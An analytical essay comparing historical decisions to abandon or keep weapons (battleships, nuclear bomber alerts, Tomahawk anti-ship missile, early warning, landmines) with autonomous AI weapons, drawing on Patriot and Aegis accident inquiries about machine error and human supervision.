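Governments have several times had to decide whether to give up a weapon their forces already had, a decision the surveys leave out. Since the 1920s they have scrapped battleships, ended nuclear bomber patrols, withdrawn short-range nuclear weapons and retired an anti-ship missile. They have also kept missile-warning computers that gave false alarms of attack, and some states have taken back landmines after renouncing them. The landmine and the anti-ship missile both count as early autonomous weapons.

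### Battleships

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. At a conference in Washington that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the three navies scrap 66 large warships, some afloat and some under construction, even though nothing was wrong with them. The treaty of February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, kept most of his plan. It fixed the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3 and stopped most new construction for ten years.

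The owners had six months after the treaty took effect to make the listed ships unfit for war, and 18 months to finish scrapping them. The treaty provided no inspectors. It could work without them because a battleship took about three years to build, in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés and reporters could watch.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, all the main rivals gave up ships together, but they went on competing in other classes. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built more of them. The Americans and the Japanese also turned some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later. The treaty had held back one type of ship for 14 years, among states that were not at war with each other.

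### Nuclear bombers in the air

From about 1960 the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles, kept B-52s carrying hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock, so a surprise attack on the airfields could not destroy the whole force. On 17 January 1966 one of these bombers collided with its tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. Seven airmen died and four bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland, and the navy took until April to recover another from the sea.

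The Pentagon cut the number of flights but did not end them. Two years later, on 21 January 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to abandon it near the American base at Thule in Greenland. One airman died, and the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated on the sea ice. The crash came two days before a Danish election and embarrassed Denmark's government, whose policy barred nuclear weapons from its territory. The United States ended the routine flights almost at once.

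The Soviet Union had no comparable flights to give up. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew patrols with nuclear weapons aboard. By 1968 the United States had good substitutes for its flights, including 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, submarines that were hard to find, and bombers that waited fuelled and armed on runways. The accidents determined when the flights stopped, but because of the substitutes, the United States lost little by stopping them. SAC still had the bombers and the bombs, so it could resume the flights. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly sent nuclear-armed B-52s back into the air for a few days to pressure Moscow over Vietnam.

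### Tactical nuclear weapons

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons meant for use on battlefields and at sea. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

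Washington feared that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads. It also had less use for its own, which were meant to stop the armies of the Warsaw Pact, an alliance that had dissolved in July. Podvig calls it remarkable that Soviet and Russian units brought thousands of these weapons home during political and economic turmoil, apparently without an accident and mostly before Western help arrived. He adds that some incidents may have gone unreported.

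The exchange took days rather than years because neither side signed a treaty or admitted inspectors. For the same reason, nobody could settle whether Russia had kept weapons it had promised to eliminate, as American officials have since alleged. Russia still has a large tactical arsenal.

### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The US Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile in the early 1980s and retired it in the 1990s without firing it in combat. The missile was designed to fly to the area where the crew expected an enemy ship, search with its own radar and attack what it found.

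The missile's range was both its main attraction and its main problem. It could reach about 450 km, far beyond the horizon of the ship that launched it, and flew at about 880 km/h, so a shot at full range took about half an hour. A target moving at 20 knots covers about 19 km in that time and could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 1,100 square kilometres. Another ship might have entered that circle, and the missile had only a limited ability to tell a Soviet cruiser from a freighter. The crew also had no link to call it back.

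Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) stresses that commanders had little confidence in what the anti-ship Tomahawk would find when it arrived. The Navy also had other reasons to retire the missile. The Soviet surface fleet, its intended target, largely stopped going to sea after 1991, and the Navy wanted Tomahawks for use against land targets after their success in the Gulf War. The Navy had doubts about identification from the start but accepted them for about a decade, while the Soviet fleet was a serious threat. The doubts therefore probably made the missile easy to drop, but they probably would not have been enough on their own.

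The United States gave up this weapon even though Russia kept its own long-range anti-ship missiles. It still had carrier aircraft, submarines and a shorter-range missile, the Harpoon. It later returned to long-range anti-ship missiles with better sensors. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, in service since 2018, can pick out its target among other ships, and the Navy has developed a new anti-ship Tomahawk with a data link.

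### Warning systems that stayed in service

Both superpowers kept their missile-warning systems after serious false alarms. These systems were closer to decision-support software than to weapons, because they warned officers of an attack and people decided how to respond. In the American system, the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado collected data from satellites and radars and passed its analysis to Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon's command centre.

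On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and both Pentagon command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the warning was convincing because the missiles followed the pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and silos, and because they appeared on screens at four sites, which made a local glitch unlikely. At least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Officers rejected the warning because the satellites had detected no launches. This took six minutes according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, and eight according to the National Security Archive.

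The attack was a simulation. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, someone had inadvertently fed test data into the live computers. NORAD's commander was less sure of the cause. In a letter to the Air Force's chief of staff, Hartinger (1980) reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Whatever the cause, the fix was to stop testing software on the system that was watching for missiles, so NORAD built a separate test site for $16 million.

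The alarms of 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos.

The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the timing of three false warnings at Strategic Air Command (SAC). On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody took action. On 3 June, it showed a few missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to their bombers to start the engines. The conference that assessed the threat closed 32 minutes after the first false display. On 6 June, the fault returned and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

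The officers had realised much earlier that the data were wrong. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, found that all the command posts realised this within minutes on 3 June, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. It took them longer to find the source, partly because NORAD, whose own screens showed no attack, had no display of what it was sending to the others.

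The first attempt at a repair failed. After 3 June engineers installed a program to stop false data from going out, but it did not stop them three days later. Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD was running the system in the same configuration as on 3 June in order to reproduce the error, which it did, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. Later changes were more thorough:

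- A program now compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD received a display of what it was transmitting.
- The line check no longer looked like an attack report.
- SAC's duty officer, who had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors first, under most conditions.

On 26 September 1983, an algorithm in a new Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. According to Podvig, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and found no malfunction, but could not see the launches in the satellites' pictures. Petrov also thought that a real attack would not come out of nowhere or consist of a handful of missiles, and he knew that the system was unreliable. He reported a false alarm, by his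 own later account within about five minutes. A commission found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. By the usual account, the Soviet Union later fixed the problem by adding a satellite that saw the same missile fields from another angle.

How close these alarms came to causing a war is disputed. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. But GAO's auditors testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive cites two scholars who criticised the Pentagon's faith in human safeguards. Scott Sagan argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment, or a political crisis, could have made officers more nervous. Bruce Blair argued that plans to launch missiles before enemy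 warheads landed had weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 has been somewhat exaggerated. Alarms reached the Soviet General Staff fairly regularly, and on such a warning it could at most have obtained a preliminary command, which launched nothing but made a later launch order possible. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before retaliating. He also describes two more worrying incidents. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting party official ran a training program without telling his superiors, and the army's command centre called off the resulting alarm only about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert. All but one recognised the mistake, and that one put its unit on alert.

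These operators had advantages that a drone supervisor often lacks. They had a second source of data, and a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so they had time for a check of six or eight minutes. They also had practice. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly two a week, and only four of them went on to a threat assessment conference. Such practice also carries a risk, and Brown wrote to Carter that repeated false alarms must not cause anyone to ignore a real one.

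Neither side seriously considered doing without early warning. If SAC had switched off its system, a Soviet attack could have destroyed its bombers on the ground, because no other equipment could have given the crews time to take off. So the Americans repaired the system and kept it, despite faults unrelated to the chip. GAO reported in 1981 that the computers did not meet NORAD's needs and that NORAD planned to replace them by the late 1980s. A later GAO review found that false reports continued and that modern equipment would not be ready before 1992. Russia also still runs its warning radars, although a December 2025 post in the *Early warning* archive of Podvig's blog, Russian strategic nuclear forces, describes the satellites as "not in good shape".

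### Landmines, banned and brought back

Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on them or touches a tripwire, whether that person is a soldier or a child. Many keep working for decades after a war, when most of their victims are civilians. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibited their use, production and transfer. It gave each party four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, and required annual reports. More than 160 states joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not.

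Armies that joined the Ottawa Treaty could use artillery, anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off by hand to do some of what anti-personnel mines had done. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, considered giving up these mines a real sacrifice and joined only in 2012. It then destroyed about a million of them.

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland followed in April. The four ministers said the military threat to NATO states bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern border. They promised to keep observing the law of armed conflict. All five withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, announced in 2025 that it would stay.

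The treaty does not let a party's withdrawal take effect while that party is fighting a war, so Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. Some other parties objected.

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed with each recent president. Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean peninsula in 2014, Donald Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed in November 2024 to send such mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 the press reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cancelled the Biden policy.

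After 2022, Russia's neighbours considered an invasion much more likely, and in 2023 Russian minefields badly slowed a Ukrainian offensive. Both changes made it seem more dangerous to be without mines, and that danger mattered most in the two-state game. Russia's own mines cannot explain the reversal, because Russia had them both when its neighbours joined the treaty and when they left. The harm to civilians had not shrunk either. These governments' own citizens would now live beside the minefields, but the governments still judged an invasion to be the worse danger.

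### Which conditions separate the outcomes

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could plausibly matter. "Danger to the owner" means harm from the weapon's accidents or errors, or from losing control of it, and excludes the weapon's cost.

| Case | Danger to the owner | Available substitute | Rival took a matching step | Others could verify | Active war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
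| Battleships, 1922 | Low | Partial: carriers, cruisers | Yes | Yes | No | Scrapped, limits lapsed after 14 years |
| Airborne nuclear alert, 1968 | High | Yes: missiles, submarines, bombers on runways | No, it had no such patrols | Partly | Not with the rival | Ended, with a brief return in 1969 |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | High, above all for Moscow | Yes: conventional and long-range nuclear forces | Yes | Hardly | No | Mostly withdrawn |
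| Tomahawk anti-ship missile, 1990s | Moderate | Yes: aircraft, submarines, Harpoon | No | Hardly | Not with the rival | Retired, similar missiles came later |
| Early warning, 1979 to 1983 | High | No | No | Hardly | Not between the superpowers | Kept and repaired |
| Anti-personnel mines, from 1997 | Low to moderate | Partial | Not Russia | Partly | No, for most parties | Given up by over 160 states |
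| Anti-personnel mines, 2025 | Low to moderate | Partial | Not Russia | Partly | Yes in Ukraine, feared by its neighbours | Brought back by Russia's neighbours |

The states in the table had at least a partial substitute for every weapon or practice they gave up, but none for early warning, the one system they kept. The entries for the two mine decisions differ only in whether war was under way or expected. No state in the table gave up a weapon while fighting the rival that weapon was meant for.

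Dangerous weapons systems were not always withdrawn. Both countries kept the systems whose false alarms had threatened them with nuclear war, while battleships, which endangered nobody in peacetime, were scrapped. Danger does seem to have influenced the timing of withdrawals, as at Thule. States also did not always wait for their rivals. The United States ended the airborne alert and retired the Tomahawk unilaterally, and over 160 states gave up mines while Russia kept its own. These cases count against the simple claim that no state will stop using a weapon its rival has, though the claim fits better when the weapon matters greatly and has no replacement. Before the carrier had proved itself, for example, each navy insisted on the others' agreement before giving up battleships.

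The importance of verification is harder to judge. The parties withdrew their tactical weapons with almost no verification, so stopping did not require it. It may matter more for whether the parties still trust each other decades later.

These conclusions rest on seven hand-picked cases. Even if each of the five conditions had only two values, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table covers only a few. The cases are also famous, and states may have quietly dropped or kept many lesser-known weapons for other reasons. Adding poison gas, cluster munitions and blinding lasers could change the conclusions. Several entries are also judgements made with hindsight. A substitute looks adequate once an army has managed with it, but in 1966 SAC's generals did not all agree that they could do without the flights. The table can help identify what to look for in a decision about an AI weapon,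 but it can't be used to estimate the odds that the weapon will be given up.

### Whether AI is worse placed

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preprint written with the help of AI tools, makes the most pessimistic comparison. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI worse placed on all of them. It is about AI that approaches or exceeds human-level general intelligence. The last column below addresses whether its argument also applies to the much narrower case of targeting software that armies already use.

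| Dimension | Nuclear weapons, in Dasdan's view | AI, in Dasdan's view | Targeting software in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | High | Extreme | Varies, very high where jamming cuts radio links |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Inseparable | The image recognition is shared, the attack mode is not |
| Verification | Possible through materials | Impossible | Very hard for code, possible for some parts |
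| Reputation | Some stigma | Prestige | Mixed, since full autonomy is unpopular |
| Entry barriers | Very high | Low | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Remote control and human analysts, at a cost |
| Time to reach an agreement | Decades | Years | Short |
| Motives | Military only | Military and economic | Mostly military |

Dasdan's main argument is that stopping military AI would require stopping economic AI, which no government could afford. This is a strong argument about AI research as a whole but a weak one about withdrawing a weapon, because an army can disable the mode in which a drone attacks without approval and not affect the AI used in factories, hospitals and offices. The claim that AI has no substitutes also fails for most such weapons, since a person can often fly the same drone, but it holds where the enemy jams the radio link. The earlier cases suggest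 that a state should find it much easier to give up autonomy where there is no jamming than at the front in Ukraine.

The preprint uses the war in Ukraine as a test. Both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons, and forecasts for Ukrainian production in 2025 reached 4.5 million. Dasdan reasons that if governance fails for remotely piloted drones, which others can see and count, it will fail even more clearly for autonomous ones. But no treaty limited such drones before the war, so the escalation doesn't show that a limit failed. It fits the 2025 decision on mines, since states under attack take what they think they need, but it is weak evidence of what the same states would accept in peacetime.

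Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification works because experts can measure something physical and agree on the result. Their example is the 1987 treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, without opening anything. AI has no similar test, because researchers studying a neural network's inner workings can't yet produce evidence that other experts would accept as conclusive. Following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies, not governments, lead AI development, that it needs no large visible plants, and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate. They suggest that formal limits may be premature and point to confidence-building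 measures, in which rivals share more about their activities without agreeing to reduce anything.

Even an inspector who could read a drone's code perfectly would learn only what the drone could do that day, because its owner can change its mode overnight. Software is also easy to copy. A navy that broke up a battleship no longer had it, but an army that deletes a targeting program from 10,000 drones may keep a copy on a pocket-sized disk. Much of the program may never have been secret, because software that recognises lorries for a delivery company can also help a weapon recognise them.

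But software is also easy to restrict, since a ministry can order a safer mode without scrapping any hardware. The repairs at NORAD support this. NORAD switched to the backup computer on the day of the second alarm, and within four months SAC's officers had new instructions to check the sensors first. In 1985, the inadequate hardware was still years away from being replaced. If the only options had been to scrap the computers or leave them alone, the dangerous arrangement would have lasted much longer.

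But the first software fix at NORAD, which took less than three days to install, did not work, and the only proof of this was a second false alarm. A change that an army makes quickly may be untested. An army that disables an autonomous mode altogether avoids this problem, because it doesn't need to find the fault first.

Of the older cases, the airborne alert is the closest parallel to switching off a weapon's autonomous mode. Ending it did not involve scrapping any bombers, so Nixon was able to revive it 21 months later. But the routine flights never resumed, because missiles and submarines had made them unnecessary. The order to stop them held for decades with nothing physical to enforce it, so a software restriction could also last if the army has another way of doing the job.

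If a state could quickly return its autonomous weapons to use, it could reassure its rivals by making that process slower. It could remove the processors that run the recognition software from its stored drones and destroy those processors while foreign inspectors watch. The state would still have the code, but it would have to buy and install new processors before using it. Finland needed only six months to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, but it still had no anti-personnel mines when the withdrawal took effect because it had destroyed its old stock.

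## What accident investigations found

The officers who judged the nuclear false alarms of 1979 to 1983 had several minutes and a second source of data. Air-defence crews often have less time and less data to check against. Their computers detect, classify and track approaching objects, and in some modes fire at them unless a person intervenes. Official inquiries into accidents with two such American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, provide the best documentation of machine error in combat.

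A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode the computer picks out threats and an operator authorises each shot. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which makes it an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop.

### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

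Patriot's radar first searches a wide area. When it finds something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks and processes only the radar returns from the range gate, a zone around that point. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in that time puts the gate in the wrong place.

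The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by one tenth to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., repeating forever, as a third is 0.333... in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the computer dropped the rest, which made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short. An hour has 36,000 tenths of a second, so the computed time fell behind by 0.0034 seconds an hour. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds behind.

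| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances from GAO imply a Scud flying at about 2,000 m/s. At Mach 5 (about 1,680 m/s), the speed the same report gives for a Scud, the last distance would be nearer 575 m. Either way, the gate was far out of place. A shift of 55 m was 20% of the gate, so the gate must have been about 275 m across. Patriot could not track a target once the shift reached 50%, which happened after about 20 hours.

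A slow clock alone would have done little harm. The computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are short by the same amount, the errors cancel. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains that they did not cancel because the programmers had inserted a more accurate time conversion in only some of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one. After 100 hours, it would calculate that two pulses one second apart were 1.3433 seconds apart, and would look for the Scud more than half a kilometre too far along its path.

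The Army had known about the shift for two weeks when the Scud hit. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down, but Israeli commanders used them. On 11 February, the Patriot project office in Alabama received Israeli recordings that showed the 20% shift after eight hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the Scud hit, because air and ground transport took time to arrange during the war.

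Units could have avoided the problem without new software by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. But officials assumed that other units did not run their Patriots continuously for eight hours or more, and they never used the Israeli data to calculate a safe limit. A simple calculation would have shown that a gate that shifts 20% in 8 hours shifts 50% in 20. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. The battery at Dhahran began its last run at about the time of that message. Restarting the computer at any point in the final 20 hours would have kept the Scud inside the gate.

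Even then, the battery might still have missed the Scud. The Army's project manager claimed success against 70% of the Iraqi Scuds, but GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the figure.

More vigilance would probably not have helped the crew, because the computer discarded the returns from outside the gate that could have revealed the error. The investigators established the cause with unusual certainty by reading the relevant programs and redoing the key calculations, which they could do because Patriot followed written rules. If a system has learned from data how to recognise targets, investigators cannot find a recognition error by reading its code, because no line contains the mistake.

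### What the Vincennes crew saw, 1988

Aegis combines a ship's radar, computers and missiles. The cruiser USS Vincennes was one of the first ships to carry it. On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding's study of how software development contributes to military accidents, four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

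That afternoon the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, defended the crew at a briefing covered by the Los Angeles Times (1988). He said the aircraft had been outside the civil air corridor and heading straight for the ship at about 450 knots, and that the crew had received electronic signs of an F-14. A Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty then found that Flight 655 had been flying slowly and climbing inside the corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the crew had misread the Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing. The data were accurate, and the ship's recordings later did not match the crew's account.

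One explanation for the reported descent is a mix-up in the numbers that Aegis gives to the objects it tracks. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, while USS Sides, another American warship, tracked it as 4131. The computer then gave the airliner the number 4131 and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere. When the Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

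Ding treats this reconstruction as plausible but unproven, and mentions another, that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude. In both versions, the display's design made the mistake more likely. Aegis did not alert operators when it reassigned a number. It also did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or falling, so operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a gunfight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that developed Aegis, recalls pleading in the 1970s for an indicator of changing altitude.

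The captain of the Sides, Carlson, independently and correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing steadily and producing none of the electronic emissions that an F-14 would. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own.

The cover memorandum to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) approved the findings and withdrew an administrative censure. Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA. An inquiry into the crew's actions will mostly find causes in the crew, so the verdict of human error does not rule out a badly designed display. But the case is evidence against the view that having a person decide is a safeguard by itself, since here people introduced the error even though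 the machine's data were correct.

### Three Patriot incidents in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles. They had no role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, counted 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft in 30 days and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending.

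In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight profile met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as the pilot began his descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The operators' display showed a missile coming directly at them.

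The battery then sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, but received no answer. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit warnings did not show, and found no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the flight. The battery could check the encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Failure to answer counted towards classifying an object as hostile, so an IFF fault made a friendly aircraft more likely to be misclassified.

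The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they reached their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died. The Ministry of Defence found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the threat had been real, the crew could have died because they waited.

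Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says about a minute, while John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, says less than 10 seconds (Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). They may be counting from different moments. A crew might use a minute to radio the neighbouring battery and ask about friendly aircraft, but could do little in 10 seconds except accept or reject the label on the screen.

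Two days later a Patriot's computer misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy, and its radar locked on to the plane. The pilot believed an enemy missile site was attacking him and fired a missile at the battery in self-defence. Nobody was hurt. Ding reports that pilots already feared flying where Patriots were operating, because the radars so often locked on to them.

About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports, so the fullest public account comes from Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, and he had access to material from those inquiries. He describes this sequence:

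1. After the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. A launcher on standby could not fire, so commanders would get a second look at each target.
2. Electromagnetic interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding adds that Patriot radars operating close together could create such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.
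3. The officer directing the battalion ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare.
4. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
5. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which opens its own radar seeker near the target. It found no ballistic missile there, but it found the F/A-18.

Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they were firing at an aircraft. The Army's board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, and said he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls the board's judgment hindsight bias. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but only if someone realises in time that the target is false.

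### Two out of eleven

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore puts the share against friendly aircraft at 18%. Ding puts it at 25% by counting three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, but in one of the three the F-16 fired, not the Patriot.

Neither figure is the chance that Patriot would attack a passing friendly aircraft. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy targets, a large share of a system's shots can be wrong even if its error rate per flight is small. Suppose a system never misses a ballistic missile but mistakes one in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile. Over 41,000 friendly flights and nine missiles, it would raise nine true alarms and about four false ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A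 tester who looked only at the error rate per flight would rate the system as excellent.

The 18% is also imprecise, because with only 11 engagements the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Inquiries follow losses, so they don't count the false tracks that crews noticed and ignored. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but nobody seems to have counted them. Without such a count, these cases cannot show how often supervisors catch a machine's errors.

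### Restricted but not withdrawn

The standby order after the Tornado shootdown was a quick restriction of the kind that software and procedures make easy. It failed because it left the automatic mode running, with the launchers' standby state as the only barrier to firing. An order to ready the launchers, which sounded like preparation, then removed that barrier. Semi-automatic mode would have been a stronger restriction, since a ready launcher would still have waited for an operator's approval. But Hawley says that engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for that mode, so choosing it would have weakened the defence that Patriot was there to provide.

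After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get approval. No Patriot fired again in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction could have done. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to approve shots.

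The United States suspended Patriot's freedom to fire within about ten days of the first death but kept the system. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, saying it had destroyed eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth. The Board expected Patriot to remain the main American air and missile defence well into the future. In terms of the withdrawal game, the harm from accidents was high, but the loss from being without the weapon was higher. Iraq had no Patriot of its own, and the pressure to keep the system came from the missiles it could stop, as with nuclear early warning. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of whether a state would keep a weapon only because its rival has the same one.

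The restriction came quickly, as would be expected if armed forces react faster when a weapon kills their own side. The Vincennes case, in which the ship killed foreign civilians, is a weak comparison. The Pentagon cleared the crew, but the inquiry had found no malfunction in Aegis that a restriction could have contained.

Repairs to Patriot took longer than the restriction and achieved less. The Army wrote new software and tested a new command post modelled on those of Aegis cruisers. In the operational test in 2006, Hawley observed that attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that Army training did not adequately prepare operators for the new version. Those who requested the software's release nevertheless largely ignored these problems. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests,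 especially when events did not follow the test script. He had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so he is not a neutral witness, but he also credits the Army with real changes, above all with accepting that the system can be wrong.

### Three explanations

Hawley focuses mainly on the crews who supervised Patriot and how the Army prepared them. Tests before the war had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Engineers did not fully correct this, and training did not cover it. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to trust the system without question, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. After 1991 the Army had also cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. Hawley argues that a supervised system with an ill-prepared crew is in practice fully automatic.

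Hawley is not sure that better training would solve the problem. People are poor at watching a machine for hours and then taking over within seconds, and he calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation "in many respects". If he is right, better training would reduce errors but could not make the supervisor a dependable last defence.

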